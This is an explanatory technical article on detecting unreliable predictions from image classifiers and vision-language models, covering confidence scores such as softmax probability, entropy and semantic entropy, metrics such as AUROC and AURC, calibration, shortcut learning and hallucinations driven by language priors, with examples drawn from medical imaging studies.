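# Confidence measures and explanation-based checks for detecting unreliable neural predictions

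## What counts as an unreliable prediction, and how is a detector of them scored?

Failure detection is the task of estimating how likely a machine-learning model is to be wrong on each individual prediction, without knowing the correct answer. It matters for models that interpret images with little human oversight, such as a network that flags findings on chest X-rays or one that steers a car. During development, engineers can easily count a model's mistakes because people have already labeled the data, for example by marking which X-rays show pneumonia. Once the model is in use, it reads X-rays from new patients, and nobody yet knows which of them have pneumonia.

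There are two main ways to detect unreliable predictions. One is to use the model's own confidence, a number in its output that tends to be higher when the answer is right. The other is to inspect the evidence behind the answer, on the theory that a prediction based on the wrong part of the image deserves less trust.

An image classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class in a fixed list. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one and can be treated as probabilities. The class with the highest number is the prediction, and that number, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the standard baseline confidence score. When several classes can be true of one image, as with findings on an X-ray, each class usually has its own decision threshold, and the margin between the logit and the threshold can serve as confidence instead. A vision-language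 model (VLM) takes an image and a text prompt and writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes probabilities over its whole vocabulary at every step, so its confidence can also be measured, though it is spread over many tokens.

Softmax produces class probabilities for any input, even one unlike anything in the training data. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) separates shifts where the correct class is still one the model can predict (a new scanner, a blurred photograph, an unfamiliar breed of ape) from shifts where it isn't, such as a meerkat shown to a classifier that knows only apes and bears. Models also make many errors when there is no shift.

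### Right answers and sound reasons

An answer can be right or wrong whether or not the visual reasoning behind it is sound. Reasoning is unsound when the model reaches its answer from image features that do not justify it, or without using any image features. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) demonstrate this in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*. They trained networks to tell moles from other skin lesions using only photographs without a ruler, then tested them on photographs with one. They also painted over the ruler with pixels from elsewhere in the same photograph and tested the networks again. Removing the ruler made some correct diagnoses wrong and some wrong ones correct. The bottom row of this table follows their experiment, and the top row is an invented example for the same kind of network.

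| | Answer correct | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning sound** | The network calls a mole a mole because of its even colour and border. | The network weighs colour and border sensibly, and calls an early melanoma a mole because this one looks like a mole. |
| **Reasoning unsound** | The network calls a mole a mole, but the diagnosis flips once the ruler is gone. | The network takes a mole for something else, and gets it right once the ruler is gone. |

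An unreliable prediction is one that is wrong, or one that is right for reasons that would fail on similar inputs. An answer can be right or wrong and its reasoning sound or unsound, and of these four combinations only a right answer with sound reasoning is reliable. A right answer with unsound reasoning is the awkward case, because it does no harm until the pattern it relies on no longer holds. For example, a classifier that relies on rulers in photos of moles will fail when the rulers are absent.

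*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common each cell is. The team wrote 200 questions about high-resolution images, had experts draw a box around the evidence needed to answer each one, and tested seven VLMs that can zoom in by cropping. Correct answers whose crop missed the evidence made up between 8% and 57% of questions, depending on the model and the type of question. Wrong answers despite a crop on the evidence made up between 0% and 28%.

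These figures are rough proxies for the table. The 57% comes from a model that used zoom on only 7% of the questions in that half of the test, so we can infer little from a missing crop about what the model used in the full image. The overlap rule also accepts any crop that contains the box, however large. A model can also find the right region and still reason badly from it. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) documents VLMs that internally attend to the right evidence but answer incorrectly. If the evidence plainly contradicted the answer, the features did not justify it, so the case belongs in the unsound row even though it would pass a grounding test.

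The "no image features" variety is easier to establish, because researchers can remove the image. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports this test on three models. Without images, all three answered 0 to every question in one task, scoring 51%, and 3 to every question in another, scoring 43%.

Most benchmarks record only whether the answer was correct, so they cannot detect correct answers that lack supporting evidence. *VISTAQA* (2026) criticizes visual question answering benchmarks in general for this. A few newer benchmarks label both the answer and its grounding. For example, *Benchmarking Answer-Grounding Consistency in Remote Sensing Visual Question Answering* (2026) counts joint success, which requires a correct answer and image evidence that supports it. Joint success can be much lower than answer accuracy. In one test condition of *Composition, Not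 Conversation* (2026), models had an answer accuracy of 0.587, but the answer and grounding were both right only 0.090 of the time.

Researchers usually grade a check on reasoning by whether it finds wrong answers. If the check flags the mole that the network recognised only because of the ruler, the flag counts as a false alarm. This way of grading can also make a confidence score look better than it is. When Anthony and Kamnitsas discarded the predictions with the lowest MSP, the share of diagnoses that were correct only because of the artefact rose among the remaining images with rulers or annotations. A poor grade therefore does not prove that a reasoning check misses unsound reasoning, but it is a good reason not to use the check to detect errors.

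Judging soundness requires some view of what the model used. The most familiar is a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the image that estimates how much each region contributed to the prediction. Some methods build the map from the network's internal activity, and others hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. Developers show the map beside the prediction because they assume a reader will notice when the evidence lies in the wrong place, as *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes. A map is plausible if it matches what a person would regard as the right evidence, and faithful if it matches what the model actually used. A map centred on the lesion when the ruler decided the diagnosis is plausible but unfaithful, which is the worst combination for anyone relying on it. An explanation-based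 check is a rule that turns a map, or some other explanation of a single prediction, into a score or a warning.

### Grading a detector

The usual metrics apply to any score, whether it comes from softmax or from a heatmap. For example, suppose a model makes six predictions. Four are correct, with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and two are wrong, with scores of 0.85 and 0.50.

AUROC for failure detection (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random correct prediction scores above a random wrong one. The four correct and two wrong predictions here form eight pairs. All four correct predictions score above the wrong one at 0.50, but only two score above the wrong one at 0.85. Six of the eight pairs are therefore in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. A value of 0.5 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the scores matters,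 and a tie counts as half a pair. Jaeger and colleagues found that in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, softmax rounds many high probabilities to exactly 1, which creates ties. For one vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the lost ordering cut AUROC from about 0.95 to 0.86.

AUROC does not measure how many errors the classifier makes. If the example included two more wrong predictions, both scoring 0.10, the classifier would be wrong half the time instead of a third, yet AUROC would rise to 14 of 16 pairs, or 0.875, because the new errors are easy to detect. For this reason, Jaeger and colleagues object to using AUROC alone. Many confidence methods change how the classifier trains, so the errors each method must detect depend partly on the method itself.

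The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) measures how well the detector finds errors. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of all errors that are flagged. If the six predictions from the earlier example are flagged from the lowest score upward, the first flag catches an error, at a precision of 1. The fourth flag catches the second error, at a precision of 2/4. The average of these two precisions is 0.75, which matches the AUROC only by coincidence. AUPR can also be computed for finding correct predictions, from the highest score downward, which gives about 0.89. The two versions differ much more when errors are rare, so an AUPR value means little unless the version is stated. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.99 for correct predictions and 0.40 for errors, from the same scores of the same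 network, which was 94.3% accurate on CIFAR-10.

Someone deploying a model tends to want a more direct measure of how often they will be wrong if they act only on the predictions the detector rates as reliable. Coverage is the share of predictions retained, and risk is the error rate among them. Keeping all six predictions gives a risk of 33%, keeping the top four (0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80) gives 25%, and keeping the top two gives zero. The risk-coverage curve plots risk at every level of coverage. In a real case, Chapagai and colleagues took the findings that one X-ray network flagged at two hospitals in Hanoi, of which 56.6% were false, and kept the half with the largest margins. This reduced the false share to 42.1%, a useful gain that still left many false flags.

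The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. For the six predictions, AURC is the average of the six error rates, about 0.19. The expected value for a random ordering is 0.33, and a perfect ordering gives 0.09. (Published code joins the points of the curve with straight lines, which gives slightly different values.) Adding the two easy errors makes the classifier worse and raises AURC to about 0.26, whereas AUROC improved. Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the primary metric because it reflects this decline in the classifier.

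*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC puts too much weight on confident errors. When an error moves up one place in the ranking, from position k+1 to position k, the sum of error rates grows by 1/k. A move from second place to first therefore adds five times as much as a move from sixth to fifth. The paper's alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of retained errors by all predictions instead of by the retained ones, so every one-place move adds the same amount. AUGRC is about 0.14 in the example. Switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the rankings of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets, so a narrow win on AURC alone is weak evidence that one detector beats another. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) also warns that AURC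 computed on predictions pooled from several training runs can differ appreciably from the average of the AURCs from each run.

### Unfamiliar inputs and calibration are different problems

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to identify inputs unlike the training data. Its test labels mark images as familiar or unfamiliar regardless of the classifier's answer. Jaeger and colleagues point out that the protocol therefore rewards a detector for keeping a familiar image that the classifier gets wrong. Anthony and Kamnitsas evaluated two scores on both tasks, MSP and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from the nearest class in the training data. The AUROCs below are for a ResNet18, a common small network.

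| Task | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs: spot the ruler | 0.493 | 0.769 |
| Skin photographs: spot the wrong diagnosis | 0.640 | 0.621 |
| Breast ultrasound: spot the added annotation | 0.558 | 0.771 |
| Breast ultrasound: spot the wrong diagnosis | 0.663 | 0.527 |

On the skin photographs, the two scores find wrong diagnoses about equally well. On ultrasound, the distance finds annotations well but is nearly useless for finding errors.

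Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern by picturing two classes as two clouds of points. Misclassified images sit mostly in the gap between the clouds, where the top probability is low. Unfamiliar images may also fall in the gap, but they may lie far beyond one of the clouds, where the top probability is very high. MSP therefore detects images in the gap but misses those far out. A measure of distance from the training data detects the far-out images, but it can miss an image at the boundary that sits among familiar ones. Training choices can also improve one of the two detection tasks while worsening the other. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained one network normally and another with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. CutMix made the network better at recognising handwritten digits as unfamiliar and slightly more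 accurate on its own task, but its AURC on that task got worse.

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A classifier that reports 0.8 for every image and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated on average, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its scores don't separate right predictions from wrong ones. Halving every score of a good detector ruins its calibration but leaves its AUROC unchanged, because the order of the scores stays the same.

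Methods that improve calibration can leave failure detection unchanged or make it worse. Zhu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, using focal loss, a training objective known to improve calibration. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 15 percentage points to under 6, but AUROC for failure detection was almost unchanged (0.849 to 0.846). Label smoothing, which also helps calibration, lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.90 to 0.81. Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm to methods that lower confidence on correct predictions as much as on wrong ones.

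Calibration and failure detection can improve together, as the earlier conference paper by Zhu's group, *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023), acknowledged. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) argues that suitable calibration can help failure detection in certain tasks. Calibration is necessary when a person has to read 0.8 as a four-in-five chance, but not for setting a cut-off, because one can pick the score that keeps errors below, say, 5% on a labelled validation set and keep using it. This assumes that later images resemble the validation images. When Jaeger and colleagues fixed a cut-off this way and then corrupted the test images with increasing severity, the error rate among retained predictions began to exceed the limit they had set.

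## What do likelihood, entropy and other confidence measures measure?

Most confidence scores for an image classifier come from the logits and softmax probabilities of a single pass through the network. *Proximity-Based Evidence Retrieval for Uncertainty-Aware Neural Networks* (Gharoun, Khorshidi et al., 2025) describes these probabilities as the trained network's relative preference among its classes, and adds that a high probability does not necessarily mean a reliable prediction. Each score reduces that preference to one number, and the scores differ in which information they keep.

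### Scores from a single pass

Softmax gives class j, with logit zⱼ, the probability pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zₖ), where the sum runs over all classes. If p₁ is the highest probability and p₂ the second highest, then the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is p₁ and the probability margin is p₁ − p₂. The logit margin, z₁ − z₂, is the difference between the logits of the same two classes.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to its own output. For a classifier this is −log p₁, which falls whenever MSP rises, so the two rank predictions identically. In training, developers minimise a different quantity, the NLL of the correct label, which can't be computed for an unlabelled image. NLL becomes useful in its own right when the output is a sentence.

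Predictive entropy, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. With base-2 logarithms, this maximum is 1 bit for two classes and 3.32 bits for ten.

The scores can disagree. Here are two invented predictions over three classes:

| Score | Formula | A: (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) | B: (0.70, 0.30, 0.00) |
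|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | p₁ | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| NLL, in bits | −log₂ p₁ | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Probability margin | p₁ − p₂ | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Predictive entropy, in bits | −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ | 1.18 | 0.88 |

The margin ranks A as more confident, because A's second most likely class has a probability of only 0.15. Entropy ranks B as more confident, because B splits its probability between only two classes. If the probabilities were exactly right for each image, both predictions would have a 30% chance of being wrong, and no score could rank errors better than MSP. Entropy or margin can beat MSP only where the probabilities are systematically wrong, for example if a network regularly gives its top class too much probability when two breeds of dog look alike.

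The choice between MSP and entropy hardly matters for a network that puts nearly all the probability on one class. *ShiftGuard* (2026) compared them for one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found differences too small to interpret from a single training run. The two scores tend to agree because a high MSP confines entropy to a narrow range. With ten classes and an MSP of 0.98, entropy must be between 0.14 and 0.20 bits, however the network divides the remaining 0.02. At an MSP of 0.95, it must be between 0.29 and 0.44 bits. These ranges don't overlap, so entropy puts the two predictions in the same order as MSP.

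With only two classes, all the scores in the table rank predictions the same way and so have the same AUROC, because the margin is 2p₁ − 1 and entropy falls steadily as p₁ rises from 0.5 to 1. An X-ray finding is a two-way decision (present or absent), but its threshold is often not 0.5. If a network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.2 and the threshold is 0.1, the system flags pneumonia, but the MSP is 0.8, which is the probability of the opposite decision, "no pneumonia". This is a good reason to use the distance from the threshold instead of MSP, as Chapagai and colleagues did.

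The energy score, −log Σ exp(zⱼ), retains the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. The logits (2, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10) produce identical softmax probabilities, with an MSP of 0.79, but their energies are −2.24 and −12.24. Lower energy counts as higher confidence. Researchers proposed the score for out-of-distribution detection, reasoning that familiar images tend to produce larger logits. It is less obviously suited to finding errors. Logits of (12, 12, 0) have an energy of −12.69, lower than the −12.00 of (12, 0, 0), so the score ranks a tie between two classes as more confident than a clear win.

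Turning a ranking into decisions requires a cut-off, and a cut-off can be much stricter on some scores than it looks. Gharoun and colleagues criticise fixed entropy limits for this reason. With two classes, an entropy below 0.1 bits requires a top probability above about 0.987, and more classes can raise that requirement. Such a limit sends many correct predictions for review. Choosing the cut-off from labelled data avoids this problem.

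### Scores from several passes

A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task, with different random starting weights or different subsets of the data. The ensemble averages the networks' predicted probabilities. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same image through the network several times, which produces a slightly different prediction each time.

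Test-time augmentation changes the image instead of the network, for example by rotating the image a few degrees or adjusting its brightness. The changes have to preserve the right answer. Mirroring a photo of a mole does this, but mirroring a chest X-ray may not, because it puts the heart on the wrong side.

Ten passes require about ten times as much computation as one. An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for training, although its members can train in parallel.

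The averaged probabilities have an MSP and an entropy like any others. Several predictions also contain information that a single pass lacks, namely how much they differ from one another. For an ensemble, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement

If two ensemble members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.53 bits are disagreement. If both members instead predict (0.5, 0.5), their average also has an entropy of 1 bit, but so does each prediction, so the disagreement is zero.

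The average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that would remain even with perfect knowledge, as when a photograph is too blurred to tell two breeds apart. Disagreement among the members estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can shrink with more data or a better model. Distinguishing the two helps someone decide whether to collect more training images or retake the photograph.

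Disagreement alone is a poor measure for detecting failures. Both ensembles in the example give each of the two classes an average probability of 50%, so a detector should flag both, but the second ensemble's members don't disagree. Members can also agree on a wrong answer, since they usually learn from the same kind of data. If both members give 0.95 to the same wrong class, the total entropy is only 0.29 bits and the disagreement is zero.

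The extra passes do not reliably help when the data change. *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology* found that established uncertainty methods worked well on familiar data but less well on slides from a new medical centre and on tumour subtypes that were rare in training. A transformed version of the ordinary softmax score declined less and needed less computation. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) cites studies that support the narrower claim that ensembles improve calibration and others that contradict it.

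### Scores for generated text

The probability of a vision-language model's whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each of which depends on the image, the prompt and the preceding tokens. The answer's negative log-likelihood (NLL) is therefore the sum of its tokens' NLLs.

Summing the negative log-likelihood (NLL) over tokens penalises long answers. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35 and an NLL of 1.52 bits. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.5 has an NLL of 1 bit, so it ranks as more confident. Dividing by the number of tokens reverses the order, giving 0.15 bits per token for the long answer and 1 bit for the short one.

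The average can hide one doubtful token among many easy ones. Nine tokens with probability 0.99 and one with probability 0.1 have an average negative log-likelihood of 0.35 bits, which indicates more confidence than the 0.42 bits for ten tokens with probability 0.75. If the sentence describes a fractured left wrist and the doubtful token is "left", the average hides doubt about the word the doctor most needs to be right. Scoring the sentence by its least likely token would catch this case, but it would also penalise unusual, harmless word choices.

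Differences in wording distort every score based on token probabilities. Suppose a VLM has four equally likely ways of reporting the same fracture, such as "wrist fracture" and "the wrist is fractured". Each has a probability of 0.25, so the NLL of whichever one it writes and the entropy over the four sequences are both 2 bits, even though all four give the same answer.

Semantic entropy removes this effect by grouping the wordings by meaning, adding up the probability in each group and computing the entropy over the groups. Here one group has all the probability, so the semantic entropy is zero. If two of the four wordings had described an ankle fracture instead, there would be two groups with probability 0.5 each, and the semantic entropy would be 1 bit.

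Nobody can list every sentence a VLM might write, so the software samples several answers and groups them. It can group two answers when a second language model judges that each implies the other, or it can turn the answers into vectors and group those that lie close together.

Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025), in *HEDGE*, tested semantic entropy and two relatives on visual question answering, using 451 questions about radiology images and 500 about endoscopy images. For each question, a VLM produced one main answer with little randomness, ten more varied answers to the same image, and ten to distorted copies of it with small rotations, colour changes and added noise. The measures were:

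- **Semantic entropy**, computed from the ten varied answers to the original image.
- **RadFlag**, the share of those ten answers that differ in meaning from the main answer.
- **VASE**, a version of semantic entropy that also uses the answers to the distorted images. It raises the weight of a meaning that is more common for the original image than for the distorted copies, and then computes the entropy.

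VASE is lower, which counts as less suspicious, when an answer loses support as the image is distorted, presumably because such an answer came from the image. For example, suppose 80% of the weight falls on one meaning and 20% on another when the image is intact. VASE is 0.94 bits if distortion leaves this split unchanged, but 0.78 bits if distortion makes the split even. This scoring is hard to reconcile with the paper's hypothesis that hallucinations are answers that become unstable under small changes to the image.

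The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing hallucinated answers from supported ones. The results use the default prompt, which asked for a concise answer, and grouping by mutual implication.

| Images and model | Semantic entropy | RadFlag | VASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology, LLaVA-Med | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.732 |
| Radiology, Med-Gemma | 0.689 | 0.667 | 0.712 |
| Radiology, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.733 |
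| Endoscopy, LLaVA-Med | 0.786 | 0.782 | 0.782 |
| Endoscopy, Med-Gemma | 0.629 | 0.625 | 0.638 |
| Endoscopy, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.866 | 0.839 | 0.877 |

The choice of measure matters much less than the choice of model. On endoscopy images, semantic entropy's score ranges from 0.629 to 0.866 across the three VLMs, while the three measures differ by at most 0.045 within any row of the table. Gautam and colleagues call VASE the most robust measure overall, though they treat differences of 0.01 to 0.02 as possible noise.

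Semantic entropy also depends on how the answers are grouped. When Qwen2.5-VL gave minimal answers to the radiology questions, semantic entropy with vector-based grouping had an AUROC of 0.651 if the software attached the question to each answer before grouping, and 0.778 if it grouped the answers alone. The VLM's answers were the same in both cases. Attaching the question probably lowered the AUROC because it made all the texts look alike. Since a second model groups the answers by meaning, its mistakes affect the confidence score.

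Semantic entropy also requires more than one varied answer. A single answer forms only one group, so the entropy is always zero and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. For Qwen2.5-VL on radiology, most of the improvement came within the first 10 to 15 samples.

The test has two limitations. A language model, not a clinician, decided which answers were hallucinations by comparing them with the reference answers. The results also omit the plain NLL of the main answer, so we cannot tell whether the twenty extra answers per question were worth generating.

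### What temperature scaling changes

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct badly calibrated probabilities. Developers divide all the logits by one positive number T before applying softmax, choosing the T that makes the probabilities best fit a labelled validation set. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, which helps when a network is overconfident. The predicted class stays the same because dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change their order.

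With two classes, the ranking of the predictions also stays the same. The predicted class's probability depends only on the logit margin divided by T, so a prediction with a larger margin always has a higher probability. Margins of 4 and 2 give MSPs of 0.98 and 0.88 when T is 1, and 0.88 and 0.73 when T is 2. The probabilities at T = 2 may match the network's accuracy much better, but AUROC does not change because the order is the same. This assumes that every prediction uses the same T. If developers fit a separate T for each X-ray finding, a pneumonia flag can move past a pneumothorax flag in the combined ranking.

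Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, write that temperature scaling leaves the ranking of MSP unchanged. With three or more classes this is not generally true:

| Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0) | 0.965 | 0.787 |
| (2.8, 0, −20) | 0.943 | 0.802 |

Raising T shifts probability from the predicted class to competing classes. The top-row prediction has two such classes and the bottom-row prediction has only one that matters, so the bottom row's MSP falls less and becomes the higher of the two. At a very low T, MSP ranks predictions almost exactly by logit margin. At a higher T, lower-ranked classes affect the ranking more.

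With many classes, changing T can therefore make failure detection better or worse, and the value that gives the best calibration may not give the best ranking. The logit margin avoids this problem because dividing every margin by the same T keeps them in order. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) also cites evidence that some calibration methods harm networks that were already well calibrated, and that some do badly when labelled data are scarce.

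### Do elaborate scores beat MSP?

Researchers have proposed many replacements for MSP, some of which use the same softmax probabilities differently. DOCTOR uses the chance that two classes drawn at random from these probabilities would differ. Rel-U also uses labelled validation data to learn which combinations of class probabilities tend to accompany errors.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) tested nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, and none of the advanced ones consistently beat the softmax baseline. The study used the same classifier for different scores wherever possible, so that every score was tested on the same errors. In another large comparison from the early 2020s, Jaeger and colleagues covered a wider range of methods and sources of failure, including distribution shifts, and the plain softmax score performed best overall.

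More recent work has not overturned this. According to Kalita and Singh, a 2026 benchmark by Steinmetz, Frouin and colleagues compared confidence scores on medical images under realistic distribution shifts and found that no single score was best across settings. Chapagai and colleagues cite the same work as showing that no score consistently outperforms simple baselines across tasks and shifts. Another score can still clearly outperform MSP on one hospital's images and do worse than MSP on another's, so someone with labelled images from the place where they'll use the model could reasonably choose the score that works best there.

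There is also contrary evidence. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) report that their score, which uses the network's internal features, matched or improved on MSP in 382 of 385 comparisons under shift, measured by AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ranking. The gains were largest where MSP was worst. This result is more consistent than the benchmarks would suggest, but it needs an independent test because Shin and Kim invented the method and counted ties as successes.

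MSP and the margin are hard to beat, but they can still perform poorly. Chapagai and colleagues compared the margin with agreement under test-time augmentation and with a heatmap-based score, using findings that two networks flagged at three sites. The margin was the best single score in five of the six combinations of network and site, with AUROCs between 0.646 and 0.685. In the sixth, augmentation agreement scored slightly higher than the margin, at 0.616 against 0.607. An AUROC of 0.65 means that a correct flag ranks above a wrong one only about two times in three.

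## Why can a model be sure when its visual reasoning is unsound, and unsure when it is sound?

A confidence score depends on how much evidence reached the model's output, not on which part of the image it came from. Suppose a network sorts photographs into cows and camels, and the margin between its two logits is the evidence from the animal plus the evidence from the background. Positive numbers favour cow, and the probability of cow is 1 / (1 + exp(−margin)). Here are four invented photographs:

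| Photograph | Animal | Background | Margin | Output | Entropy, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant cow on grass | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | cow, 98% | 0.13 |
| Clear cow against a plain wall | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | cow, 98% | 0.13 |
| Camel on grass | −1.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | cow, 92% | 0.39 |
| Half-hidden cow against a plain wall | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | cow, 62% | 0.96 |

The distant cow and the clear cow produce the same output, so MSP, margin and entropy are the same for both. No formula applied to that output could separate them, because the network adds the two numbers and the output reflects only their sum. If both cows are moved to a beach, where sand contributes −3.5, the network classifies the distant cow as a camel with 95% confidence but still classifies the clear cow as a cow, with 62% confidence.

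The other two photographs show a worse problem for failure detection. The network is wrong about the camel and is right about the half-hidden cow for a good reason, but every confidence score is higher for the camel.

As in this example, the last layer of a real network computes each logit as a weighted sum of features. But one feature may respond to both the animal's hide and the grass, in which case the logit can't be split cleanly into animal and background parts.

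### Shortcuts that training and test data share

Grass is a shortcut here, meaning a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. Training lowers the negative log-likelihood of the correct label, and relying on grass can lower it as much as relying on hooves.

The network's weight of 3.5 for grass can even be correct. If cows and camels are equally common, and animal and background vary independently within each class, the correct weight depends only on how much more often grass appears behind cows than behind camels. When grass is 33 times as common behind cows, the correct weight is the natural logarithm of 33, which is about 3.5. If its evidence from the animal is also accurate, the network is right about 98% of the time on photographs like the distant cow, and it will have good accuracy and calibration on a test set from the same collection.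 But at a zoo that keeps both animals on grass, the grass doesn't help tell them apart. The correct probability for the distant cow is then 62%, and the network still outputs 98%.

*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) gives two examples from classifiers of natural images. Its method takes a candidate phrase, finds the direction in the network's internal features that would match the phrase better, and measures how fast the predicted class's logit rises along that direction. For an image that the network labelled "goldfish", the method picked out the glass aquarium. For a jay that the network labelled "little blue heron", it picked out "wetland habitat", and most training photographs of that heron do show wetlands. The goldfish label is plausible, but the aquarium is a doubtful reason for it. Relying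 on the setting in the same way led the network to mislabel the jay.

These are selected illustrations, so we can't infer from them how common the problem is. The method also measures only whether a phrase raises the logit. In the cow example, it could show that the grass term is positive without showing that the animal term is small.

In a preprint, Venugopal et al. (2020) ran two networks on 611 chest X-rays, 157 of which showed consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). They counted suspect cases among the consolidations that each network correctly flagged. A case was suspect if the region the network highlighted did not match the radiologist's box. A radiologist then looked for another sensible reason for the highlight, because evidence outside the box can be legitimate. On a brain scan, for example, a blocked artery is a good reason to report a stroke even if the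 damaged tissue is elsewhere.

No sensible reason was found for 2 of the first network's 90 correct flags (2.2%) and 16 of the second network's 120 (13.3%). The second network also detected more of the consolidations (76% against 57%), so it would have ranked higher if only correct answers were counted.

I would not read much into the exact rates. The 2.2% comes from a system that includes detectors trained to draw boxes around lung opacities, whereas the 13.3% comes from heatmaps that the team converted into boxes. A highlighted box passed if it enclosed the radiologist's box, which could hide failures. An unfaithful heatmap could instead make sound reasoning look unsound. The study still shows that a correct flag on an X-ray doesn't guarantee that the highlighted evidence makes medical sense.

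### When the model answers with what it expects

A vision-language model's language component has learned which words tend to occur together, so after "a table set with a knife and a", the word "fork" is probable whatever the photograph shows. This language prior, like background grass, influences the output with evidence that didn't come from the object in question.

*NoLan* (2026) looked for this effect by comparing a VLM's output probabilities with those of its language model given only the text. The two differed clearly when the VLM answered correctly and very little when it hallucinated an object. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) varied the object in the question instead. VLMs were accurate on objects that were present and on randomly chosen absent ones, but less accurate on absent objects that usually accompany what the image shows.

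*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tests VLMs on images that conflict with the prior. Each of its 554 image pairs has a normal picture of a familiar subject and a version edited to show an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. People counted the parts correctly in 98.9% of the normal images and 97.5% of the edited ones. Across 16 VLMs, average accuracy fell from 91.6% on normal images to 49.5% on edited ones, where 77% of the errors were the usual count. The models gave the usual count more often when a part had been removed (64–67% of images) than when one had been added (22–36%).

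"Language prior" is a slightly misleading name for this failure, because recognising the subject in the picture seems to trigger the expected count. Replacing the subject's name in the question, such as writing "animal" for "parrot", barely changed the results, so keeping the name out of the prompt won't prevent the failure. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on the edited images by 4.3 percentage points. Telling the models that some images were altered also added only 4.3 points, and letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8.

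A model can contain the evidence for the right answer and still answer wrongly. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested VLMs on images of animals with three or five legs and found an accuracy of 2.12%, although a simple classifier reading the vision component's internal features reached 95.26% on leg counting. *Seeing but Not Believing* found that even when VLMs answered wrongly, their deeper layers attended more to the relevant region than to the rest of the image. Alzahrani and colleagues found less attention to the counted parts when the answer followed the prior. These two findings are compatible, because a region can receive more attention than its surroundings and still less than a correct answer requires.

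The problem also occurs with medical images. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) edited images to contradict what is usually true. GPT-5 (a 2025 model) answered 31.5% of the paper's medical questions correctly and gave the expected but wrong answer to 66.3%.

### How confident are these errors?

A strong prior doesn't always produce a confident error. If the prior contributes 3 towards "two ears" and the image contributes −2.8, the margin is only 0.2 and the model's probability is 55%, which is a useful warning. The error is confident only when the prior is strong and the image evidence is weak or barely used. On average, lower confidence does accompany errors. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) found higher entropy when a VLM generated hallucinated nouns than when it generated correct ones.

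*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) measured the exceptions most directly. It ranked each VLM's answers by how sensitive they were to the image, then counted the answers in the least sensitive fifth that were wrong but had above-median softmax confidence.

| Benchmark | Wrong and confident, among the least image-sensitive fifth |
|---|---|
| HallusionBench (illusions and misleading figures) | 25–30% for most models |
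| MMVP (image pairs that vision components confuse) | 10–25% |
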